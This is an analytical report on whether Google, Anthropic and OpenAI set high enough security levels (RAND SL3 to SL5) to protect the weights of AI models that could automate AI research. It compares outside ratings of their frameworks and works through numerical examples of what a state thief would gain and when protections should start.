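Google reports that none of its models has reached either research threshold, so its framework doesn't yet recommend SL3 or SL4 for any of them on research grounds. Google found no significant "end-to-end" acceleration with Gemini 4 Argon, but parts of the work, such as coding, could still be much faster if experiments or other steps limit the overall pace. The finding also doesn't show that Argon is worse at research than Claude, because Google and Anthropic have different staff, chips and ways of working, and they measure acceleration against different baselines.

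## Outside judgements of whether the targets are high enough

Google and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can automate AI research, and OpenAI hasn't yet specified what it would require. The most serious criticism of SL4 is that RAND designed it for less determined attackers than such a model would attract. Several organisations also rate the companies' safety frameworks. The scores are useful, but they mostly reflect how clearly and firmly a company has written down its commitments, so a company could score well even if its target is too low.

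### The case for SL5

A model that can replace research teams is most useful to an organisation that already has chips, data and researchers. The governments of the most capable states, and companies they can direct, are among the few that do. If a government shared Google's view of how quickly a thief could build on such a model, it would have good reason to make stealing the model a top priority.

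SL4 covers only standard state operations. A top-priority operation can have ten times as many people, a hundred times as much money and several years instead of one. If states would commit those resources to stealing model weights, Google and Anthropic have chosen a target that does not cover the attackers who would gain the most, and only SL5 covers them.

A developer can't recall a stolen model, so a single theft is enough to do the damage. This is a reason to base the security target on the most capable attacker likely to try, even if most attackers are much weaker.

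The target also affects what a company builds. Some SL5 measures need years of planning, so if a company builds its data centres for SL4 and later decides it needs SL5, upgrading them may be expensive or impossible.

People working on SL5, including Nevo and the SL5 Task Force, have mostly argued for making it available, which is a weaker demand than requiring it for every model that automates research. A company could support the task force's work and still keep SL4 as its target for now.

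Some of the experts RAND consulted feared that SL5 wouldn't work. If they are right, the case for SL5 is weaker, because a developer could take on all the burdens of SL5 and still have its weights stolen.

Stronger security slows research. Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of a rival state, a theft would wipe out the whole lead, and the chance of a theft in the next year is 40 percent with SL4 and 10 percent with SL5. The expected loss is then 4.8 months of lead with SL4 (0.4 × 12) and 1.2 months with SL5. By this measure, SL5 is worth having only if it sets the developer back by less than 3.6 months over the year, a 30 percent slowdown.

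These numbers are invented, but two people who agree about the threat could still disagree about SL5 because they expect different slowdowns. The calculation also considers only the developer's lead. If the main worry is that a thief would use the model to develop weapons, staying ahead offers less protection, and a larger slowdown might be worth accepting.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced the most detailed ratings of the frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on the July 2025 edition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account of the method and scores. It assesses 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

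Scores for each criterion range from 0 percent, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100 percent, if it deals with the subject as well as possible. The criteria belong to four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it sets thresholds and goals for its protections, which protections it plans, and how it makes and checks decisions. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed them for consistency. A promise that a company "will" do something generally scores higher than a statement that it "may".

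All the scores are low, with a median of 18 percent. A framework that combined the companies' best provisions on each criterion would score only 51 percent. Stelling and colleagues used an aspirational standard because investors and regulators may expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33 percent and Google DeepMind fifth with 20 percent. Google placed fifth largely because it scored 11 percent for governance. Without the governance criteria, OpenAI would lead with an average of about 33 percent, compared with about 29 percent for Anthropic and about 23 percent for Google.

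These overall scores say little about weight security. The criteria that deal with it directly, or with what happens if protections fall short, give a different picture:

| What the criterion covers | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the security goal for each capability threshold | Below 50% | 75% | 10% |
| Gives reasons why the protections match the thresholds | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
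| Shows that the security measures would meet the goal | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Has outsiders verify that they meet it | 25% | No process mentioned | 25% |
| Commits to stopping development if protections fall short | 50% | 25% or less | 50% |

Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI close to the top of 12 companies overall, but lowest for describing a security goal. They marked it down for not stating what would count as sufficient, and marked Anthropic down because it had never defined the ASL-4 Security Standard.

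Google did well because it names RAND levels and connects them to particular capabilities. Stelling and colleagues quote with approval Google's argument for strong security at its acceleration threshold. Google also received 50 percent for setting a *quantitative* security goal, which seems generous because the RAND goals it follows use words such as "most" and "likely".

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their method is that they can assess whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company could score highly for defining its thresholds even if it had set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Similarly, Google's 75 percent is evidence that it has described its security goals well, but not that SL4 would be enough.

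G42 received the highest score for describing a security goal, 90 percent. It wants its most sensitive models to be very hard for anyone to steal, including state-sponsored groups. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. G42's goal is arguably more demanding than SL4 because, unlike SL4, it isn't limited to standard operations. But the framework covers only biological threats and cyber attacks, so a model's ability to do AI research would not make it subject to the goal.

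The scores for actual security measures also depend on how much a company writes. Amazon came first with 74 percent, partly because it spends nearly three pages on its infrastructure and names the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each received 40 percent because they described the measures for a lower threshold in detail but said much less about the higher ones. Criticizing that lack of detail is fair for research automation, where the higher thresholds call for the strongest protection.

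Stelling and colleagues rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so their scores don't reflect the changes in version 3.0. SaferAI had updated its ratings again by July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to governance. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read evidence collected up to 3 June and gave each company a letter grade from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. The institute did not tell them how to weigh the indicators, and it averaged their grades.

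Anthropic received C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received C. Safety Frameworks is the area closest to the security targets. SaferAI provided its indicators and shared its evidence, but the panel gave its own grades. The table shows how these grades changed across the July 2025, December 2025 and 2026 editions.

| Edition | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
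| July 2025 | C | D+ | C |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| July 2026 | B- | C | C+ |

Between the last two editions, Anthropic's and Google's grades moved in the opposite direction from their security requirements. Anthropic's grade rose while it gave up its binding security requirement for research automation. Google's grade fell while it kept SL3 and SL4 for its research thresholds and raised its security level for misuse.

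The grade may have improved because the area also covers how companies identify risks and govern themselves, and Anthropic's new policy added regular Risk Reports and rules for outside review. The reviewing may also have affected it, since the panel gained a member between the editions and reviewers can change which indicators they emphasise. A better grade for a framework therefore doesn't mean that the company has promised to protect its weights better.

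The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely publish that information. Its main recommendations to the three companies don't include a higher security level. The institute praises Anthropic's tests of whether models can do AI research on their own and criticises xAI for publishing no data on the subject, but testing for this capability is separate from protecting a model that has it.

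eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform in use. This matters for anyone choosing a supplier, but also for weight security, since a company could have a good framework and a badly protected copy of its model.

### What other comparisons add

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which parts appear in the same 12 companies' policies, but does not score them. It finds that 11 of the policies cover the security of model weights. The exception is the policy of Naver, a South Korean company. Like Stelling and colleagues, METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

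According to METR's list of the dangers that each policy covers, only six of the 12 policies name AI research as a capability of concern: those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other companies may protect their weights for different reasons, but their policies give them no specific reason to increase security when a model starts to automate research. Google and Anthropic both recommend SL4 to the whole industry, but half of the companies with a published policy hadn't yet mentioned the capability that would call for it.

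AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the analyst Zach Stein-Perlman, covers a wider range of safety practices. Stein-Perlman last updated it in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it doesn't cover Google's or Anthropic's current policy.

The raters disagree most visibly about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 percent and Google 20 percent, but they report that AI Lab Watch gives Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The Future of Life Institute also rates Google higher. Stelling and colleagues say the results differ because they read only the frameworks, where Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models, while the other two raters also count research and published tests.

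None of this shows which of the two would better protect an automated researcher. In METR's comparison, Meta's framework covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons but not AI research. A company can therefore score higher than Google overall without having any security target for automated AI research.

Reviewers disagree more sharply about OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Stelling and colleagues single it out as a rare example of a threshold with numbers, while the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI could confirm the threshold had been crossed only after years of progress. Both points are reasonable, since the numbers make it easier to check the threshold and to see how late it might take effect.

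### High enough for what risk?

It is hard to say whether SL4 is high enough without knowing how much risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks defines acceptable risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. OpenAI comes closer than most because it puts rough figures on severe harm, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

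A stated limit on the risk of weight theft would make a developer's choice of security level much easier to examine. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer would accept at most a 1 percent chance of losing its weights to a state over several years, and that it expected 20 independent attempts. It would then need about a 99.95 percent chance of defeating each attempt, because 0.9995^20 is about 0.99. A company that published such a limit would have to explain why a security level designed to stop "most" state operations was enough to meet it, or openly accept a higher risk.

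The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and that OpenAI and Google also make theirs measurable. This would help, but it would be hard to do because nobody has much experience of state attacks on automated researchers from which to estimate the probabilities. A precise figure based on guesses could also give false confidence. Outsiders would still learn more from a rough range with stated assumptions than they do now from the words "adequate" and "sufficient".

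Critics also object to how much the companies leave to their own discretion. Stelling and colleagues note that companies often promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them in advance, and that it is often unclear who has the final decision. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says it remains unclear which body inside Google could halt a deployment independently of its executives. These procedural gaps also affect the level of security, since an internal judgement at Google can replace SL4 with something lower.

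In a broader criticism, thezvi's detailed review of version 3.0 argues that the policy "lacks security mindset", the habit of assuming that a plan will fail if an opponent can find any way to make it fail. In thezvi's view, versions 1 and 2 at least aspired to it. The criticism is about Anthropic's plans as a whole, but it applies well to weight security. Anthropic's plan for automated research starts from projects the company expects to complete, rather than from what the most capable state could do to it, which is where a company with this mindset would start.

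### How the companies reply

Anthropic's main answer to demands for the highest security is that a single company may be unable to provide it. This is a good reply to anyone who wants SL5 for research and training immediately, but it doesn't show that SL4 is high enough, because SL5 could be the right level for a model even if no developer can reach it yet.

A developer in that position would have to either hold the model back or continue with protection it knows is too weak. It could avoid this choice by setting a target it can reach, but that target would not cover the risk from top-priority operations.

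Supporters of Anthropic's new policy also argue that a promise is worth little if the company won't keep it. According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes at Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a supporter writing in a personal capacity, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The essay concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding than it was.

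This is a fair description of the old policy but an awkward defence of it, because if the old commitments were never very firm, people who trusted Anthropic because of them were relying on less than they thought. Thezvi raises the same issue, asking whether Anthropic benefited from promises it later abandoned. GovAI on balance prefers honesty about constraints, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

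The law may give companies another reason to promise less. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will apply SL4" takes on a legal risk that a company writing "we may" largely avoids. The fine is small compared with the cost of training a leading model, so it probably isn't the main reason for cautious wording. Still, it means companies face opposing pressure from raters, who reward firm promises, and lawyers, who advise against them.

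A company's actual security may be better than its stated target, and Google says this may often be true of its own. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections are aimed at non-state attackers, but they include limits on outgoing data and two-person approval, which might also slow down a state. Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may underrate a company with strong internal practices and a sparse framework.

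They also warn that, conversely, a company can write a detailed framework and then fail to follow it. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's abilities and tests) despite having committed to sharing its evaluation results. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's practices are better or worse than its framework.

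## What a thief would gain from stolen weights

How secure a research model should be depends largely on how much its weights would help a thief. Some people think a thief would get an automated research workforce and wipe out the developer's lead. Others think the weights are only one of several things a research programme needs and soon go out of date, so protecting them isn't worth slowing research a lot.

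In Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that all of America's investment in AI won't matter if China can copy the finished model or the key technical secrets. A theft would matter most if automated research speeds up AI as much as some people expect. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, through better software alone. A thief with a copy of the model and enough chips might speed up its own progress in the same way.

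On the second view, the thief gets the model only as it was when stolen, without the developer's chips, internal tools, training data, unpublished methods or experienced staff, while the developer keeps training better models. Strict security also slows the developer every day, even if nobody attempts a theft. Google makes a mild form of this argument when it says that workflows around the model would produce much of the speed-up.

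### What comes with the weights

A thief gets research labour, and that labour is becoming more useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic comparison of AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models from 2025. Choosing the right experiment is one reason experienced staff are supposed to be needed, so a thief now seems to get part of that skill with the weights.

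A stolen model would still be much less reliable at some tasks than others. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Those failures would matter most to a thief without good engineers of its own.

A thief who steals the weights also avoids a lot of the computing that the developer did to create the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Some of those experiments failed or served other projects, but the thief benefits from the successful ones without running any of them. The thief would still need to run its own experiments to build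 the next model.

### What is missing

The thief needs chips both to run the stolen model and to carry out the experiments it proposes. Research agents used to take a negligible share of a developer's compute, but that share is growing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

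How far a shortage of chips would hold back automated research is the main technical dispute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note, asks how fast AI software could improve if a developer had unlimited AI researchers but no additional chips. It uses a standard economic formula:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is compute, L is research labour, and ρ measures how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is below zero, adding labour can raise the pace of progress only up to a limit. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy put that limit at between 2 and about 100 times the current pace. Epoch AI preferred an estimate from American manufacturing, ρ = −0.4, which gives a limit of about 6 times the current pace.

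Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible. Abundant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop failing ones early, and more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Forethought also points out that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs that the world's chips could support fell. This counts against the objection that only experiments of that size matter.

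There is little direct evidence to settle this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, tried to estimate how well labour replaces compute in AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would keep speeding up its own improvement without any more people or computing power, a question that applies to a thief with a fixed stock of chips. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that research effort would have to rise by at least 15 percent for each additional ECI point. For the period since early 2025, they put the rise at roughly 9 percent per point. They get this figure by spreading a fourfold productivity gain, reported by Anthropic's engineers, over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), though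 they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

So a thief who stole one of today's models and had no way to get more chips probably couldn't start a runaway process. This is only modestly reassuring about the models SL4 is meant for, because the return per point is rising and a model that automates research would be well beyond today's. METR (2026), in a note that shares two authors with the paper, says it cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

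Internal tools are probably the easiest gap to fill. A thief would have to rebuild the software that launches experiments, tracks results and connects the agents to one another, but a model good enough to automate research should be able to write much of it.

Data is harder to judge. The stolen model has already learned from the developer's data, so the thief can use the model without the data. A successor would need new training data, including the practice tasks for reinforcement learning that developers now spend heavily on. Cunningham and colleagues cite Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another group who think data won't be a bottleneck. They also expect that AI could help build the practice tasks, in which case the stolen model would supply part of what the thief lacks.

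### How much computing power might a thief have?

There seems to be no reliable public measurement of the computing power that China, or any other likely state attacker, could devote to AI research. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports disagreement even about how far behind China is. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, estimated in June 2026 that the United States led by six to nine months, while others doubted that good benchmark results meant China had solved its compute problem.

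In AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, China puts all its new AI chips into one site. The site eventually holds about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, as much as a single top American laboratory. China still falls behind in software, so it steals the leading company's weights. The scenario isn't evidence that a real theft would go this way, and its result depends heavily on the assumption that the thief already has the chips.

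Any estimate would also go out of date quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in the world's AI computing capacity. If a thief started with a tenth of a developer's capacity and grew at that rate, it would reach the developer's present level in about two years. The developer would have grown too, so the thief would still be behind, but it could then run as many agents as the developer runs today.

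### A worked example

Imagine a developer that runs 30,000 research agents. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that leading laboratories will have effective workforces in the tens of thousands within a year or two, so the number isn't outlandish. The other assumptions are invented:

- The developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 20 for agents and 80 for experiments.
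- The thief has 10 units.
- An agent takes the same amount of compute wherever it runs.

| | Agents | Units left for experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30,000 | 80 |
| Thief, same split as the developer | 3,000 | 8 |
| Thief, half its compute on agents | 7,500 | 5 |
| Thief, all its compute on agents | 15,000 | 0 |

The thief can't run as many agents as the developer, even if it runs no experiments. If it divides its compute between agents and experiments as the developer does, it can run a tenth as many of each.

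That could still be a large gain over what the thief had before. Suppose it employed 300 researchers, used all 10 units for experiments, and finds each stolen agent as useful as one of its staff. Its research labour rises 11-fold, from 300 to 3,300, while its compute for experiments falls to 0.8 of what it was. Forethought's formula then gives these results:

| How well labour replaces compute | Thief's new pace of research |
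|---|---|
| Very badly (ρ = −1) | 1.5 times the old pace |
| Epoch AI's figure (ρ = −0.4) | 2.1 times |
| Fairly well (ρ = −0.2) | 2.5 times |
| No fixed ceiling (ρ = 0) | 3 times |

The dispute about bottlenecks makes little difference for a thief with 3,000 agents, who would be far below most of the ceilings, though it matters a lot for a developer with millions. Adding more agents might not help the thief. Using Epoch AI's figure, 7,500 agents would give only 1.8 times the old pace, because running them would take too much compute away from experiments.

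If the thief had as many chips as the developer, as in AI 2027, it could run all 30,000 agents and the same experiments. The value of the weights therefore depends far more on the thief's computing power than on the choice of ρ.

### If the stolen model is four months old

A stolen model stays as capable as it was when it was taken, so a thief that needs four months to get it working still gets the same boost to its own research, only later. But the thief loses ground to the developer, which has a better model by then.

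Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of this loss. They imply that the best models gain about 5.5 ECI points in four months, from more training compute and better algorithms together. Each additional point is equivalent to having roughly 16 to 35 percent more agents. Compounded over 5.5 points, that is equivalent to having 2.3 to 5.2 times as many agents, so the thief's 3,000 older agents would do the work of only about 600 to 1,300 of the developer's newer ones. The estimate is very uncertain because the conversion from model quality to number of agents combines two separate studies and is out of date.

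If automation had doubled the developer's pace, four months would add about 11 points, and the 3,000 agents would be worth only about 100 to 600 new ones. Stolen weights would lose their relative value fastest when they seem most dangerous. This gives a thief a reason to target models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China already has strong incentives to do so.

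The developer's lead would shrink and then grow again. Suppose a theft brings a thief from nine months behind to four. If the thief then progresses at half the developer's pace, it will be nine months behind again after ten months. Without the theft, it would have been 14 months behind by then. In this example, the theft leaves the lead permanently five months shorter than it would have been, and the thief can try again.

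Falling behind again matters much less to a thief who wants the model for building a weapon or carrying out a cyber attack, because those tasks may require only a certain level of ability from the model.

### Algorithmic secrets as a rival target

The thief could also steal some of the knowledge it lacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain algorithmic insights are in some respects more valuable strategically than any single model. A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a better training method improves every model it builds afterwards. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made language models much more useful. Anyone who had stolen this technique before publication would have had an advantage in every model they built later.

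Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, likewise gives weights and algorithmic secrets separate security levels.

Whether a thief should prefer weights or algorithms depends partly on how many chips it has. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so the best algorithms may be less useful to a thief who can't train at the same scale. The usual estimate of a model's capability is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute. If both are 100 for the developer, the result is 10,000, and a thief with the same algorithms and a tenth of the compute gets 1,000. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues use as an illustration, algorithms help only up to the level of the available compute, and the thief gets 100 (10 × 10).

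A thief who steals weights doesn't need to do the large training run, because the developer has already done it. A state short of chips might therefore gain more from the weights, while a state or company able to train its own leading models might prefer the developer's secret methods. Those methods can also become worthless within weeks if someone else discovers them, though Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some may remain uniquely valuable for years.

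SL3 or SL4 controls on weights would only partly protect these secrets. Background checks, insider threat programmes and well-defended networks help protect both weights and secrets. But limits on outgoing data, which slow the copying of a very large file, don't stop an employee from explaining a method over dinner. Workshop participants consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

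A company could therefore have SL4 protection for its weights and level 2 protection for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe this combination as reasonable if the weights are the likelier target, but it would leave the insights open to the state operations that SL4 is meant to stop. Secrets are also lost legally, because people change jobs all the time and take what they know with them, as Brundage notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. A rival can even imitate a model by training on its answers (distillation), without stealing anything from the developer's systems.

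A company also cannot protect its methods while neglecting the weights. A model trained on internal code and documents may be able to reproduce some of them, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include control over such training data in their list from level 2 upwards. A stolen research model might also rediscover methods that the thief failed to steal. Treating the theft of weights and the theft of methods as alternatives makes less sense as models become able to do more of the research.

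### What high security costs in research speed

Much of the case against SL4 and SL5 depends on how much they would slow research, and the evidence on that is mostly expert opinion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to become a noticeable constraint at level 3. Their list of level 4 measures for protecting insights includes isolated networks, strict rules on foreign travel, and a ban on AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, all work happens at approved sites, and some staff might have to live there.

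The experts largely agreed that these measures would be expensive, and those who stressed the cost generally didn't deny the need for strong security. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. That disagreement is hard to resolve because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the disruption without estimating how much research a company would lose.

Dividing information between teams is probably the part with the biggest drawbacks. Brundage points out that it leaves fewer people looking at each problem, which may slow progress. It is especially awkward for AI research, because a new model combines work on data, architecture and training, and someone has to understand how they fit together.

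Protecting weights should slow research less than protecting insights at the same level, because many researchers can work with a model through an interface and never handle the file. The slowdown also depends on which work the controls delay. In a project split evenly between staff work and waiting for experiments, controls that make staff work take 30 percent longer lengthen the project by 15 percent, which reduces the pace of research by about 13 percent. If the controls also make experiments take 30 percent longer, the pace falls by about 23 percent.

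Automation may change how much security measures slow research. Travel rules and guarded buildings don't slow a software agent, so if agents do most of the research, the most unpopular measures will affect a smaller part of the work. But agents lose time too when they can't reach the internet, another team's results or the main cluster. Anthropic's mock research environment is meant to measure this kind of loss, and a published figure from it would be more useful than more expert opinion.

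## Whether weights must be secured before a threshold is known to be crossed

A company usually learns what a model can do only after training it. If the company waits to strengthen security until it has confirmed that the model can automate research, a thief can take the weights in the meantime. If it acts earlier, it may slow its own research to protect a model that turns out to be harmless. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all provide for early action in some form, but their commitments differ considerably.

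### Why security might have to come first

A developer that tightens security only after its weights are stolen can't get them back. Security tightened too early can be relaxed later. The developer wouldn't recover the money and research time it had already spent, but those losses are limited and predictable.

A thief can also take a model before testing is finished. Google requires a full assessment of critical capabilities before a new model's first external release, with lighter checks on intermediate versions. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish comprehensive tests within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. The company's researchers may already be using the model during that time.

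A test result also describes a model only as it was when tested. Someone who steals a model that falls just short of a threshold can train it further or build better software around it. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people might later get a model to do. Anthropic left a safety margin in its 2025 tests in case someone stole a model in the following months and used it to create one that crossed a threshold, though it acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. By the same reasoning, a developer should protect some models that are still below the threshold, and it has to decide how far below the threshold that protection should start.

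Building strong security also takes longer than building a new model. RAND's guide gives a timeline of six to 12 months for SL3, while OpenAI's figures imply that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 took about 20 weeks in 2024. A company that started work on SL3 when a worrying model appeared would make one or two more such advances before finishing. If new generations arrived every four weeks, as in OpenAI's definition of Critical, it would make six to 13.

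### Why research thresholds detect late

Google's acceleration threshold and one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical can be met only after AI progress has sped up. For that to happen, a company has to train a model and give it to its researchers, who then have to use it to build better models. The company can measure the improvement only after these steps, but the first model is worth stealing from the time it is trained.

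Noisy measurements add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that the best models gain about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 1.3 points a month. If the pace doubled, scores would rise above the old trend by another 1.3 points each month. Individual models often land a little above or below the trend. If a company therefore ignored differences smaller than five points, it would need three to four months of doubled progress to notice the change.

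METR finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's research threshold. If so, Anthropic's announcement on 10 November came almost four months late, even though its definition of the threshold lets it count an acceleration that it expects but has not yet seen.

Thresholds based on what a model can do, such as Google's automation threshold, should in principle allow earlier detection, but a convincing test can take a long time. Anthropic had this problem with biology, where its models passed most of its quick tests. It could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and Anthropic noted that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Testing whether a model can replace a research team on projects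 that last for months would probably be just as slow.

### The case for waiting

Early security slows work on every model it covers, including those that never become dangerous. How much this matters depends on how likely the model is to be past the threshold. In the earlier example of a project split evenly between staff work and experiments, controls on staff work reduced the pace of research by about 13 percent, which costs about 1.6 months of progress over a year. Suppose that:

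- the developer is 12 months ahead of its rivals
- theft of a model past the threshold would wipe out that lead, while theft of a lesser model would do no harm
- the controls reduce the chance of theft during the year by 30 percentage points.

If the model is certainly past the threshold, the controls save 3.6 months of lead on average (0.3 × 12) and lose 1.6, so they are worth having. If there is only a 20 percent chance that it is past the threshold, they save about 0.7 months on average and are not worth having. The controls break even at a probability of about 44 percent (1.6 ÷ 3.6).

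With these invented numbers, securing the weights is worthwhile well before a developer is sure it has crossed the threshold, but not when a crossing is only a remote possibility. If theft could do ten times as much harm as erasing a lead, the break-even probability would fall to about 4 percent, and being unable to rule out a crossing could be reason enough to act.

The developer also has to estimate the probability, and its forecast may be too early or too late. This uncertainty is a reason to wait, as is often claimed, only if a false alarm would be worse than a missed warning. That is hard to argue when a missed warning could lead to an irreversible theft.

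A better reason to wait is that people can design protection more sensibly once they understand the threat. Google says it can't always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier, and that it may settle the details when a model reaches a critical level. Similarly, Anthropic said in 2025 that by the time models could automate sophisticated cyber attacks, there might be evidence that they didn't need stronger safeguards, for example because defenders could use the same abilities.

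This is a good argument for delaying measures that depend on a particular model or attacker. It works less well for data centres and special hardware, which take a long time to build whatever the threat. A company could also design isolated networks, order equipment and test prototypes while most of its researchers worked as usual, and restrict their daily work only when a threshold looked close. That would cost money but take relatively little research time.

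### What each company promises to do early

| Policy | Early signal | What the company does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, version 3.1 | A model reaches an "alert threshold" | Assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response, usually including mitigations | Which measures must be ready before the model reaches that level |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A model "appears likely to cross" a threshold | Starts work on safeguards | When it must finish them |
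| OpenAI, version 2 | A forecast that a model will reach Critical | Requires additional safeguards during development, including security controls | How it makes the forecast, and what the controls must achieve |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (replaced) | Tests can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold | Treats the model as if it had crossed | What ASL-4 security consists of |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of AI progress | Publishes its assessment of the risks, in some cases with outside review | Which security level its own models must have |

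Google designs its alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The margin between the alert threshold and the critical level must therefore cover the progress Google expects between assessments. Google says it may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if models improve faster than expected. These adjustments are especially important for the research thresholds, because a model near them may itself be speeding up progress. A margin that would last six months at the expected pace would last three if the pace doubled.

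After an alert, Google can also conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and change the alert threshold. This is sensible if the first threshold was too low. But the framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds, so an outsider couldn't easily tell whether a change was justified or just convenient. Google promises early mitigations only "where appropriate". It may leave their details until a model reaches the critical level, so it could have an automated researcher before it had built much of what SL4 requires.

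OpenAI promises to start work when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. But the work may not be finished in time. If OpenAI began building SL3 protection when a model seemed three months away from a threshold, RAND's timetable implies that it would finish three to nine months after the model crossed it.

OpenAI's rule for models forecast to reach Critical is stronger, because it requires safeguards during development. OpenAI can also choose an unfinished model version for testing if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. OpenAI doesn't specify how probable it must be that a model will cross the threshold, or how far ahead it must forecast. With Astra, OpenAI introduced stricter controls while Critical was still only a possibility.

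Anthropic's early policies had the clearest rule. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next level. The first policy also included a buffer, so tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a threshold even if it were scaled up sixfold.

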